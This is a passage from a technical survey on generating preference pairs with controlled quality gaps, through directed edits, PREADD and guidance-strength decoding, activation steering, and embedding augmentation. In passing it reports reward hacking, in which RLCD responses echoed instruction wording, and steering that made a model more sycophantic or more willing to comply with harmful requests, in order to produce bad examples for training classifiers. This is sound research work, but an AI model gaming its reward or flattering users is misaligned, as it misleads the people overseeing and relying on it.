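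These ratings are averages, and one of the judges was GPT-5-mini itself, so they don't show how often the intended change was the only one. Even the published examples contain unintended changes. An edit meant only to mention the source of an answer also corrected "FM system" to "FM systems". Another, meant to add a question about which kind of wave the user had in mind, also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. Both unintended changes improved the response, and such improvements could cancel out a small intended flaw.

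The intended change can also fail to appear. Rao and colleagues had two large models check whether the edited answers contained the requested kind of error. If the counts cover all of the roughly 64,000 requests, the models found it in only 61% to 74% of the answers, depending on the kind of error and the model. The models may have missed some errors, but a label based on the editing instruction alone would be unreliable for many of these pairs.

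Some attributes are also hard to change separately. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model made a text less formal by adding interjections and filler phrases, which lengthened the sentences and so changed the text's reading difficulty too.

He and colleagues avoided much of the labelling problem by starting from pairs people had already labelled. They kept the preferred response and edited the rejected one to include a superficial feature that the reward model scored highly, while trying to keep its quality the same. For the wine stain, this might mean giving the hot-wash answer a more confident opening. The edits made the pairs harder without making the responses closer in quality. A reward model fine-tuned on these pairs did better on two tests of bias than one fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary pairs, and the two did about equally well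 on a general test.

### Cost, precision and wrong labels

Applied to the wine stain, the procedures compare as follows.

| | Softer wording | Altered request | Directed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer | A fresh answer, perhaps without the detergent | Good advice for removing cooking oil | The original answer with the detergent step deleted |
| Model calls per pair | Two | Four, including the rewrite and the check | Two, or one if a good answer already exists |
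| Control over the difference | A few uneven steps | Little, since a small change to the request may leave the correct answer unchanged | One aspect, sentence or word at a time |
| Typical wrong label | The model ignores the instruction, or the "better" answer happens to be worse | The answer to the altered request also suits the original | The edit does no harm, or improves something else |

Counting calls understates how many tokens editing uses, because the model must read the first answer before writing the second. If RMBoost's 30% token overhead excludes the filter, which discards a quarter of the pairs, each remaining pair takes about 1.7 times as many tokens as an unfiltered RLCD pair, not counting the judge's tokens. Shen and colleagues estimate that, at April 2024 prices, generating the data with GPT-4 still cost only about $41 for question answering and about $149 for summaries.

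For close pairs, editing is probably worth the extra effort. A developer can compare the two texts word by word and discard any pair with an unintended correction. Two separately written answers differ in too many places for that. But the developer can't tell from the comparison alone whether the change matters. Replacing "cold water" with "cool water", for example, may not make the advice any worse.

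## Adjusting how strongly a prompt steers decoding

A developer who runs the model directly can change how strongly a prompt affects the output without changing its wording. To generate each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. PREADD, which the RLCD paper suggested for making close pairs, changes these probabilities before the decoding rule picks a token.

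### Multiplying the effect of a prompt

PREADD runs the model twice at each step, once on the text so far and once on the same text with a short prefix in front. In their experiments on film reviews, Pei and colleagues used the prefix "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion." For each candidate token x, PREADD computes how much the prefix changes the log-probability:

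d = log P(x | prefix, text) − log P(x | text)

Ordinary prompting amounts to adding d to the log-probability without the prefix. PREADD first multiplies d by the control strength α, which gives

log P(x | text) + α × d

Substituting the definition of d and taking exponentials turns this into the sampling rule:

P_α(x) ∝ P(x | prefix, text)^α × P(x | text)^(1−α)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

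Suppose a review begins "The film was" and only three words can follow. Without the prefix, "dull" has a probability of 0.5, "superb" 0.3 and "long" 0.2. With the prefix, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. At α = 0.5, the rule multiplies each word's two probabilities and takes the square root, which gives √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 for "dull", √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.424 for "superb" and √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2 for "long". Dividing each by their total, 0.940, gives final probabilities of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.21.

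| α | "dull" | "superb" | "long" | Effect of the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.13 | Reversed |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 | Weaker than ordinary prompting |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Ordinary prompting |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 | Exaggerated |

The prefix multiplies the odds of "superb" against "dull" by five, from 0.6 to 3. Each further unit of α multiplies them by five again, so they reach 15 at α = 2, and each unit below zero divides them by five. The word "long" has a d of zero, and its probability changes only because the three words' probabilities must add up to 1.

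A close pair needs two settings with slightly different effects. For example, "superb" has a probability of 0.42 at a strength of 0.4 and 0.48 at a strength of 0.6.

### The same formula in classifier-free guidance

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took the same formula from image generation. An earlier technique there used a separate classifier to estimate how well an image x fitted a description c, and multiplied the image's probability by P(c | x)^γ. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x), so the generator's own probabilities can replace the classifier:

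P(x) × P(c | x)^γ ∝ P(x | c)^γ × P(x)^(1−γ)

The right-hand side is PREADD's rule with γ in place of α. The left-hand side helps to interpret the control strength, which sets how heavily a response's fit with the prompt counts. This interpretation is only approximate for a language model, because the method rescales the probabilities after every token rather than once for the whole response.

PREADD leaves only the prefix out of the second pass, whereas Sanchez and colleagues, in their basic experiments, left out nearly the whole prompt, including the question. When making close pairs, the user's request should appear in both passes. Otherwise, at γ = 0.5, the request would have less influence on the output, and a response could be worse simply because it was off topic.

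Negative prompting allows this. It replaces the missing prompt with a second prompt, written c̄, that describes what to move away from:

log P(x | c̄) + γ × [log P(x | c) − log P(x | c̄)]

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on system prompts, which set an assistant's standing instructions. The negative prompt was the default instruction, and the other prompt was an edited version that asked, for example, for a sad response. For each of 1,740 combinations of system prompt and user request, GPT4All-J wrote one response without guidance (γ = 1) and one with a guidance strength γ chosen at random from 1 to 6. At γ = 3, people judged that the guided response followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons and the unguided response did in the other 25%. The guided responses stayed as relevant to the user's request at that strength, but relevance began to fall at γ = 4. These were in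 effect preference pairs generated at two strengths of one prompt, although the researchers used them only for evaluation.

Negative prompting also works with RLCD's opposed prompts. If c is the positive prompt and c̄ the negative one, γ = 1 produces RLCD's preferred response and γ = 0 its rejected one. Values in between blend the two prompts, so a developer could make the responses more similar by generating them at γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.4 instead.

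Papers start their strength scales at different points, so anyone copying a setting needs to check which scale it uses. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives a general formula in which a strength of 0 means ordinary prompting, so half strength in PREADD's terms is −0.5. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), which contrasts a custom system prompt with a default one, also puts ordinary prompting at 0.

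### Barring implausible tokens

High strengths can make very rare tokens likely. Suppose a stray fragment of computer code could also follow "The film was", and the prefix makes it a hundred times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. At α = 2 its probability is 0.7%, at 2.5 it is 5%, and at 3 it is 28%. Pei and colleagues report that text tends to degenerate once α exceeds about 2.5 in magnitude, and they blame this kind of boost to nonsensical tokens.

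A plausibility threshold prevents it. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which compares a strong model with a weak one. At each step, the method bars any token whose probability under the prompted model is less than a set fraction τ of the most likely token's:

keep x only if P(x | prefix, text) ≥ τ × (the highest P for any token, given prefix and text)

A common choice for τ is 0.1. In the film example the cutoff is then 0.06, which removes the code fragment and keeps all three words. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added this threshold to classifier-free guidance and found modest gains. *SyRuP* (2026) instead limits the choice to a fixed number of the model's most likely tokens, while *DoubtLess* (2026) keeps the most likely tokens that together cover a given share of the probability.

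The problem hardly arises when α is between 0 and 1, because the rule then takes a weighted geometric mean, which always lies between the two original probabilities. At α = 0.5, the code fragment has a probability of about one in a hundred thousand before rescaling. Rescaling could raise that substantially only if the two prompts produced such different distributions that few tokens were likely under both.

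Negative strengths need a different threshold. Decoding at α = −1 is meant to favour tokens that the prefix makes less likely, but a threshold based on the prefixed text may exclude them. It makes more sense to base the threshold on the text without the prefix.

### What strong steering achieves and costs

Pei and colleagues' toxicity test shows why negative strengths are useful. They took the 1,000 most toxic prompts from a public collection and had OPT-6.7B, a model without instruction training, continue each one. An automatic scorer gave the continuations an average toxicity of 0.375. Adding an instruction not to write toxic text raised the average to 0.441. PREADD instead used a prefix that described the continuation as threatening, profane or stereotyped, and steered away from it with α = −1, which reduced the average to 0.299.

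PREADD's lower toxicity came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts a text, rose from 62.9 to 69.1. People rated 400 continuations from each method and judged 43.8% of PREADD's to be toxic, compared with 56.0% of the base model's. They judged 56.5% of PREADD's to be fluent, compared with 61.5% of the base model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

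An earlier version of the human test is more relevant to preference pairs, because raters compared two continuations side by side. They judged PREADD's less toxic in 43 of 100 pairs and the base model's less toxic in 30, with no preference in the other 27. Pei and colleagues abandoned this format because raters penalised continuations for being only slightly less fluent or relevant than the alternative. Reward models, however, are trained on comparisons like these. A developer who labelled each pair by its control strength would have mislabelled 30 of the 73 pairs where raters saw a difference.

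In the sentiment task, the model had to continue the opening of a film review with the opposite sentiment. With α = 2, PREADD continued 63.1% of positive openings negatively, compared with 30.7% for ordinary prompting and 16.8% for the model on its own. Perplexity rose from 51.3 without a prefix to 68.4. The continuations were also less similar to the opening, scoring 0.253 instead of 0.306.

Strong guidance can also make answers less accurate. Sanchez and colleagues asked two models to reason step by step through arithmetic problems. A little guidance helped, partly because more responses ended in a readable answer. At high γ, the answers were still readable but more of them were wrong. Programming results were similar. The smallest model tested solved 11.0% of problems on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. The share solved at least once in 100 attempts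 fell from 22.0% to 17.6% over the same range, which suggests guidance also reduced the variety of the programs.

These side effects can produce wrong labels. Suppose a developer strengthens a prompt for helpful answers and labels the response generated with the higher γ as better. On a mathematics question, that response may follow the prompt more closely but contain more errors. If it is also less fluent, the reward model may learn to favour awkward text.

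### Tests at fractional strengths

An appendix to the PREADD paper tests other strengths on toxicity, gender bias and sentiment. The sentiment tests include one strength between 0 and 1. The table gives the share of positive reviews that the model continued negatively. The row for zero is the base model's result from the main experiment.

| α | Negative continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 51.3 |
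| 0.5 | 22.6% | 52.5 |
| 1 | 41.2% | 56.0 |
| 1.5 | 54.3% | 64.7 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| 2.5 | 61.2% | 73.1 |
| 3 | 46.6% | 88.3 |
| 5 | 47.8% | 194.4 |

Half strength had a measurable effect and barely reduced fluency. This is encouraging for close pairs, since the two responses should be hard to tell apart by how natural they sound. But halving the strength cut the effect by about three quarters. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 added 5.8 percentage points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 added another 18.6.

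At α = 1, PREADD is mathematically the same as ordinary prompting, and Pei and colleagues say they used the same prefixes for both. Yet PREADD at α = 1 scores 41.2% in the appendix table, while prompting scores 30.7% in the main experiment. With 1,000 reviews, the gap is too large to be chance, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some way. This makes it risky to compare the result at α = 0.5 with the base model's.

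For toxicity and gender bias, the appendix covers only negative strengths, including −0.5. On the toxic prompts, a strength of −0.5 lowered the score from 0.375 to 0.329, about 60% of the reduction at −1, with no loss of fluency. The gender-bias test measured how far the probability of a female pronoun after an occupation was from one half. That distance fell from 0.201 to 0.179 at −0.5 and to 0.157 at −1, so half the strength had half the effect, compared with only about a quarter of the effect on sentiment.

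A developer therefore can't infer the prompt gap from the strength and has to measure it for each attribute. The measurements also come from one small model, with continuations of at most 64 tokens. Sanchez and colleagues' programming and system-prompt tests don't supply the missing data, because they start at γ = 1.

### Drawing a pair at two strengths

The procedure below generates both responses from the same two prompts and changes only the control strength. The plain prompt can be an ordinary instruction or, as in RLCD, the opposite of the steering prompt.

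```
function respond(request, plain, steering, strength):
    response = empty
    repeat until the response ends or reaches the length limit:
        p = next-token probabilities given plain, request, response
        q = next-token probabilities given steering, request, response
        allowed = tokens with p at least 0.1 × the highest p,
                  or with q at least 0.1 × the highest q
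        for each token x in allowed:
            weight[x] = q[x]^strength × p[x]^(1 − strength)
        sample a token in proportion to its weight
        add the token to response
    return response

for each request:
    first  = respond(request, plain, steering, 0.6)
    second = respond(request, plain, steering, 0.4)
    store request, first, second and both strengths
    leave the plain and steering prompts out of the training text
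```

If the steering prompt asks for the desired attribute, the prompt label marks the first response as better. Unlike the published threshold, the one in this procedure keeps a token that is plausible under either prompt. This still removes nonsense, but it doesn't exclude tokens that the weaker response needs.

Using the same prompts for both responses doesn't remove shortcuts, because the difference d contains everything that changes with the prompt, including the length of the answer. Sanchez and colleagues suggest listing the tokens whose probability the prompt raises or lowers most, which could help expose these shortcuts. For a prompt about a dragon flying over Paris, words such as "dragon" and "cathedral" became more likely, while "Queensland" and "1913" became less likely. Such a list might have revealed RLCD's politeness problem early.

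*DoubtLess* suggests a way to limit differences in length. It shortens a model's reasoning by taking the difference between the token scores under a "brief" prompt and a "verbose" prompt, and adding it to the model's ordinary scores. It then restores the original scores of the tokens that end the reasoning, so the contrast doesn't directly push the model to stop. A developer making pairs could likewise restore the original score of the token that ends a response.

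Another useful feature of *DoubtLess* is that its strength of zero means an unsteered model, even though it uses two opposed prompts. Applied to preference pairs, the rule would be

log P(x | request) + s × [log P(x | positive prompt, request) − log P(x | negative prompt, request)]

with s = 0.2 for one response and −0.2 for the other. Both would stay close to the model's ordinary responses, which are what the reward model will eventually have to score. This version needs three passes per token.

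Whichever rule the developer uses, similar strengths do not guarantee similar responses. Once the model has written "The film was superb", both passes take those words as input, and the rest of the review will probably be positive at either strength. One early choice can therefore produce a large quality difference. The control strength sets only the average gap, and the gap in any one pair also depends on sampling. A developer could try to reduce this variation by using the same random numbers for both responses, so that they often share an opening and diverge later. This idea is speculative, and a shared opening would not help keep the endings close.

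The procedure also takes more computation. Two responses of 200 tokens each require about 800 token predictions instead of 400, not counting the prompts. With the same computation, a developer could sample four ordinary responses and have a judge pick two that are close in quality. Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance with using the extra computation to run a model twice as large. They found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, and each approach did better on two of the other four.

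Access to the model may be a bigger obstacle than the extra computation, because both passes must continue from the same sampled token and the rule needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens at every step. Pei and colleagues note that PREADD could technically run through OpenAI's GPT-3 interface, but less efficiently.

### Newer work on contrasting prompts

Since 2024, researchers have applied the same idea to a wider range of prompts, mostly to make a model follow them more closely. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. *SyRuP* contrasts a system prompt with a neutral placeholder and adds a trained score for how well each candidate token follows the system prompt. Setting the weight of either the contrast or the score to zero leaves only the other.

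*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is better suited to producing close pairs, because its method is designed to weaken a prompt's influence as well as strengthen it. The method compares the model's predictions with and without a piece of context, such as "I am a toddler" before a question about Newton's second law, and scales the difference. Applying only part of that difference would personalise the explanation only partly.

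Some adjustable weights control the balance between objectives rather than the strength of a single prompt. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, give each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, an "expert" prompt and an "adversarial" one. At each step they divide a token's probability under the expert prompt by its probability under the adversarial prompt, then combine these ratios using a weight for each objective. With only one objective, the weight multiplies every token's ratio by the same number and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled, so it could not bring two responses closer together on harmlessness alone.

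Fu and colleagues' prompts also depend on a reward model. They sampled responses, scored them with that model, and had a stronger language model write instructions to encourage the highest- or lowest-scoring ones. This is useful for someone who already has a good reward model, but less so for someone training their first.

Both Fu and colleagues and Mu and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the model was trained. Contrasting prompts raised the helpfulness score of Llama-2-7b on one dataset from 0.47 to 1.03. After training with PPO, the same model started at 2.68 and gained only 0.18, and on another dataset its score fell slightly. Mu and colleagues saw consistent gains in how well Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed system prompts, but little or no gain after further training with DPO. A model that already follows a prompt well may have little room to improve at strengths above 1.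 Fractional strengths could still work, since such a model should behave quite differently with and without the prompt. A strength chosen for one model may therefore not suit another, or even a later version of the same model.

*ECO Decoding* (2025) adjusts the steering strength at every token according to how spread out the probabilities are. It steers dialogue with attribute probabilities instead of a second prompt, but the same adjustment could apply to PREADD. For preference pairs, a fixed strength is easier to record and interpret, because a varying strength could steer two responses generated under the same setting by quite different amounts.

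### Decoded responses as training data

None of these methods was designed to produce preference pairs, but a related method has produced them. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two versions of a model instead of two prompts: the model after DPO training on human preferences and the same model before it. At each step, the method picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during DPO, subject to a plausibility threshold of 0.1. PREADD's formula approaches the same choice as α becomes very large, which explains why the threshold matters so much. Performance peaked at thresholds between about 0.1 and 0.2.

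Berdoz and colleagues then used the method to expand a small set of preferences. They trained a model with DPO on 10% of a dataset and generated new pairs for the same requests, using alignment-aware decoding for the chosen responses and ordinary sampling from the DPO model for the rejected ones. The decoding method alone determined the label, much as the prompt does in RLCD, and no judge compared the responses. They trained the original model on these pairs, used the resulting model to generate better chosen responses, and repeated the training. When scored by a separate reward model, the final model came close to one trained on the full dataset.

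This shows that labels based on a decoding rule can be accurate enough to train a model. It is weaker evidence about close pairs, because Berdoz and colleagues wanted the chosen response to be clearly better. In a separate human evaluation, people preferred alignment-aware decoding to the better of two ordinary samples, as picked by a reward model, in 73.5% of comparisons. The paired responses also differed in sampling as well as control strength. The chosen response took the top-ranked token at every step, while the rejected one involved random sampling, so a reward model trained on the pairs might learn to recognise the sampling method. A closer match for the RLCD suggestion would use the same sampling for both responses and a milder contrast. Berdoz and colleagues mention a related method, decoding-time realignment, which imitates different degrees of DPO training without retraining the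 model and might supply such intermediate settings.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also uses contrastive decoding to obtain training responses, in this case from small models. The best contrast strength was 0.5 for a 3B Qwen model and 0.4 for a 3B Llama model, so even models of similar size needed separate tuning. The labels for its DPO stage, however, come from a conventional method in which the model writes five responses to each request and a reward model picks the best and the worst.

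## Adjusting strength inside the model

PREADD changes a model's token probabilities after the model computes them. Activation steering acts earlier, by changing the internal numbers the model uses to compute those probabilities. The strength of steering is also adjustable. Researchers have already trained classifiers and language models on steered text.

### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

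A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often more than thirty. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Activation steering assumes that an attribute such as honesty or toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of hidden states, so moving the hidden state in that direction should produce more of the attribute.

To find the direction, a developer collects pairs of contrasting examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining". The model reads each example, and the developer records the hidden state at the last token. In the most common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering vector v is the average difference over N pairs:

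v = (1/N) × Σ [h(positive example) − h(negative example)]

While the model generates a response, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h at each step:

h ← h + λ × v

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first pair of examples differs by (2, −1) and the second by (4, 1), so their average difference, v, is (3, 0). The differences in the second number cancel out because they reflect something particular to each pair, such as the weather. At λ = 0.5, steering changes a hidden state of (2, 2) to (3.5, 2). At λ = −0.5, steering changes the same state to (0.5, 2), which moves the output away from the attribute.

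### What the strength means

Unlike PREADD's α, which matches ordinary prompting at 1, λ has a fixed meaning only at 0, where the model is unsteered. The effect of λ = 1 depends on the length of the vector, which some researchers rescale to 1, and on how many layers they steer. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) found usable strengths of about 1 to 8 when steering a few layers, but only 0.2 to 0.8 when steering all of them.

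Fractional steering strengths are also less predictable than fractional values of α in PREADD. With α between 0 and 1, the output stays between two distributions that the model produces under ordinary prompts. Steering has no such limit, because the later layers process the altered hidden state in ways that the developer can't calculate in advance. But steering needs only one forward pass per token, while PREADD needs two.

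Steering also requires more access than PREADD does, because the developer must read and change hidden states during generation. Commercial interfaces rarely allow this, so *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) used smaller open models. The vector must also come from the model it will steer.

### Finer control than wording

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared steering with prompting as ways to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express emotions such as anger and joy. In the prompts, they varied the intensity of the emotion with words like "slightly" and "intensely". GPT-4o judged whether open-ended responses expressed the intended emotion and rated their fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. Without steering, the model scored 5.0 for fluency and 4.7 for coherence.

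| Method | Responses with the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, medium intensity | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt, high intensity | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector in two layers, λ = 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector in two layers, λ = 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector in all layers, λ = 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, λ = 0.8 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Changing λ had a large effect, but changing the wording of the prompt had little. Similarly, Rao and colleagues found little difference between asking for "minor" and "moderate" errors. Strong steering badly damaged the text, but at λ = 3 in two layers, the responses read about as well as prompted ones. This is encouraging for close pairs, which need weak steering.

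The vector can also change attributes that the developer meant to leave alone. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered the model towards joy, it became less likely to correct false information in a question and more likely to comply with harmful requests. If a developer used such a vector to make one response in each pair more cheerful and labelled that response as better, some of the preferred responses would also be less truthful.

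Chen and colleagues chose steering for their preference pairs partly because they considered opposed system prompts too coarse and too prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without the intended improvement. Some of RLCD's responses echoed the wording of the instruction that described the attribute. Steering avoids this shortcut because it uses no such instruction, though the vector may still make particular words more likely.

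### Steered text as training data

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of steered text as training data. Safety classifiers, which flag toxic, false or otherwise unwanted responses, need examples of such responses, but well-trained models rarely write them. The paper tested whether steering could supply these examples.

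They studied four kinds of bad response:

- unfaithfulness, where an answer contradicts or goes beyond the document it should rely on
- toxicity
- hallucination, where a response contains false statements
- sycophancy, where a response agrees with the user regardless of accuracy

For each one, they extracted vectors from 128 contrasting pairs in four ways. The first two were CAA and a version of CAA that rescales the vector to length 1. The third trained a logistic regression to separate the hidden states of good and bad examples and used its weights as the vector. The fourth, recursive feature machines, is a more flexible method that learns which directions best predict the attribute.

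In the first part of the study, Deshpande and colleagues steered OLMo-2 at 7B and 32B, in all layers, at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. This gave 320 combinations, each with 100 responses of up to 256 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each response showed the intended attribute, a measure the researchers called steering success. A reward model that scores coherence separately rated the text.

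They also measured diversity, which earlier steering studies had neglected. One measure was the variety of words within a response. Another was how much a compression program could shrink a whole set of responses, since repetitive text compresses more.

As λ rose, success generally increased while coherence fell. Diversity across a set of responses also fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and attribute, all except sycophancy on the 7B model, with correlations as low as −0.93. Diversity within a single response fell less, and hardly at all for unfaithfulness and toxicity. A developer who reads the responses one at a time could therefore miss that they have become more alike.

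Stronger steering also mostly shortened the 7B model's responses and lengthened the 32B model's. Length could therefore predict the label in preference pairs generated at two strengths, and whether the label went with longer or shorter responses would depend on the model.

The smaller model gave better results overall. It scored significantly higher on a combined measure of success, coherence and diversity in 8 of 16 combinations of attribute and method, while the larger model scored higher in two. The comparison covers only two models from one family, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size in general.

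### How well the classifiers performed

For the second part, Deshpande and colleagues used only OLMo-2-7B, at seven steering strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. They replaced the bad responses in each original training set with steered ones, kept the original good responses, and trained Mistral-7B to tell the two apart. They labelled the steered responses as bad because of how the model had produced them, much as one might label responses by their prompts, and no judge checked them. For comparison, they trained two other classifiers for each attribute, one on the original data and one on bad responses from a prompt they had refined over several rounds.

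They tested every classifier on real, unsteered responses and reported AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random bad response as more likely to be bad than a random good one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Attribute | Original data | Prompted data | Best steered data | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 (normalised CAA, λ = 0.9) | 2 of 28 |
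| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 (normalised CAA, λ = 0.6) | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 (normalised CAA, λ = 0.7) | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 (feature machines, λ = 0.4) | 0 of 28 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four attributes. On unfaithfulness, it closed about half the gap between prompted and original data, and on sycophancy it closed about a fifth. But most settings did worse than prompting. Only 29 of these 112 runs beat it, as did 12 of 24 further runs that steered a single layer.

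The headline comparison also gives steering an advantage, because it compares the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run. This advantage is enough to explain steering's lead on hallucination. The steered run with the highest score on the validation data, which a developer could see before the final test, scored 0.988 on the test, just below prompting. Steering would still lead on sycophancy and unfaithfulness if the runs were chosen this way. On sycophancy, however, the prompt limited responses to two sentences, while steered responses could be much longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

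Deshpande and colleagues use unfaithfulness to illustrate why a moderate strength works best. Averaged over the four methods, AUROC was 0.655 at λ = 0.4, 0.663 at 0.6 and 0.617 at 1.0. The decline at high strengths is clearer than the small rise before it. With ordinary CAA, AUROC was highest at the weakest setting (0.693) and lowest at the strongest (0.569). The best strength for that method may therefore be below 0.4, where the researchers trained no classifiers.

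The effect of a given λ depends on the length of the steering vector. In the hallucination results, data generated at λ = 0.7 gave an AUROC of 0.653 with ordinary CAA and 0.966 with normalised CAA. The two vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length.

Steering one layer instead of all of them still required tuning. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with normalised CAA on unfaithfulness, using four layers and strengths from 7 to 19. The best single-layer result, 0.692 in layer 6 at λ = 9, nearly matched the best result from steering every layer. But all seven all-layer settings beat prompting, while about half of the single-layer settings did.

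### A combined measure for choosing λ

Training a classifier for every setting takes a lot of compute, so Deshpande and colleagues looked for an easier way to predict which settings would yield good classifiers. Success at producing the attribute was misleading on its own, because settings that produced more of the attribute tended to yield worse classifiers. This held for all four attributes, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.79.

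They recommend the harmonic mean of success S, coherence C and diversity D, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 across the strengths tested:

H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

The harmonic mean penalises a low value on any one measure. A setting that scores 0.9 for success and coherence but 0.1 for diversity has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. A setting that scores 0.6 on all three has a harmonic mean of 0.6.

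When all layers were steered, this measure correlated positively with AUROC for every attribute, whereas the harmonic mean of success and coherence alone correlated slightly negatively for unfaithfulness. The improvement was modest. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, depending on the measure of diversity, and were statistically significant only for sycophancy and toxicity. They were higher in the single-layer runs, at 0.62 to 0.65.

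The rescaling also favours moderate strengths. If success rises steadily with λ and coherence falls steadily, the weakest setting scores zero for success and the strongest scores zero for coherence, so both have a harmonic mean of zero. This would rule out some of the most useful settings for producing close pairs. A developer could keep coherence and diversity but replace success with a measure of how close the two responses are.

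### From single texts to preference pairs

The study doesn't answer the main question about close pairs, because its classifiers judge single texts rather than pairs of responses, and Deshpande and colleagues didn't select examples by their distance from a decision boundary. They left strengths below 0.4 out of the classifier tests because the responses were too similar to unsteered ones, but a developer making close pairs wants that similarity.

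The training sets also contained steered text on only one side, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise side effects of steering, such as repetition, instead of the attribute. Steering both responses in a preference pair, for example at λ = 0.1 and λ = −0.1, should reduce this problem because both would have some side effects. The responses could still differ in length, because steering in opposite directions could lengthen one and shorten the other.

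Weak steering doesn't guarantee a correct label. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier findings that, even for attributes that respond to steering, it moves a substantial share of examples the opposite way. A label based only on λ would be wrong for many of these.

*VERS* (2026) uses steering to generate varied worked solutions for training a reasoning model. It then builds DPO pairs, labelling them by the solutions' correctness and length rather than by λ. A steered solution can be the preferred one or, if it is wrong, the rejected one. Because the labels depend on a separate check, the method only works where correctness is easy to verify.

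### Changing embeddings instead of text

LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), makes altered copies of the response embeddings from existing preference pairs instead of generating text. Each embedding is the model's final hidden state after processing the request and the response. A small reward model then learns from these embeddings.

LENS creates the copies in four steps:

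1. A small network, the encoder, compresses each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16. During training, an extra term keeps the compressed versions of preferred and rejected responses apart.
2. LENS adds random noise to the 16 numbers several times and keeps the most plausible results.
3. A second network, the decoder, expands each result back to 4,096 numbers.
4. LENS pairs original and synthetic versions of the preferred response with original and synthetic versions of the rejected one. The original label carries over.

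The size of the noise, σ, works somewhat like a control strength. But the noise has no chosen direction, so it can move the two responses closer together or further apart.

Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the difference between two responses can shrink. Let r* be the best scoring function that their small reward model could learn from unlimited preference data. If e⁺ and e⁻ are the original embeddings and ê⁺ and ê⁻ the synthetic ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the allowed chance of failure),

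r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2L(Gt + ε)^a

where t = σ × √(d + 2√(d × ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ)) and d is the number of compressed dimensions, here 16. With the paper's noise variance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, t is about 0.64.

The other terms come from the assumptions. The score r* must change smoothly, so that two embeddings a distance x apart differ in score by at most L × xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. The decoder must not magnify any distance by more than a factor of G. Compressing and expanding an embedding without noise must never move it by more than ε. The proof also assumes that the parameters of the decoder and the reward model stay within fixed bounds.

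Suppose the last term in the inequality is 1. A pair that originally differed by 3 points must still differ by at least 2 in the right direction. A pair that differed by 0.5 could end up at −0.5, which would put the rejected response ahead and make the label wrong. The guarantee therefore covers only pairs that originally differed by more than 1, which leaves out the close ones.

The last term is also hard to estimate. Tao and colleagues report an average squared error of about 0.83 for compressing and expanding, but the theorem uses a maximum, and they don't estimate L or G. Instead, they scored the synthetic pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 preference pairs. The average score difference fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their original order. They don't report how this share varied with the original difference, but most reversals were probably among the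 closest pairs.

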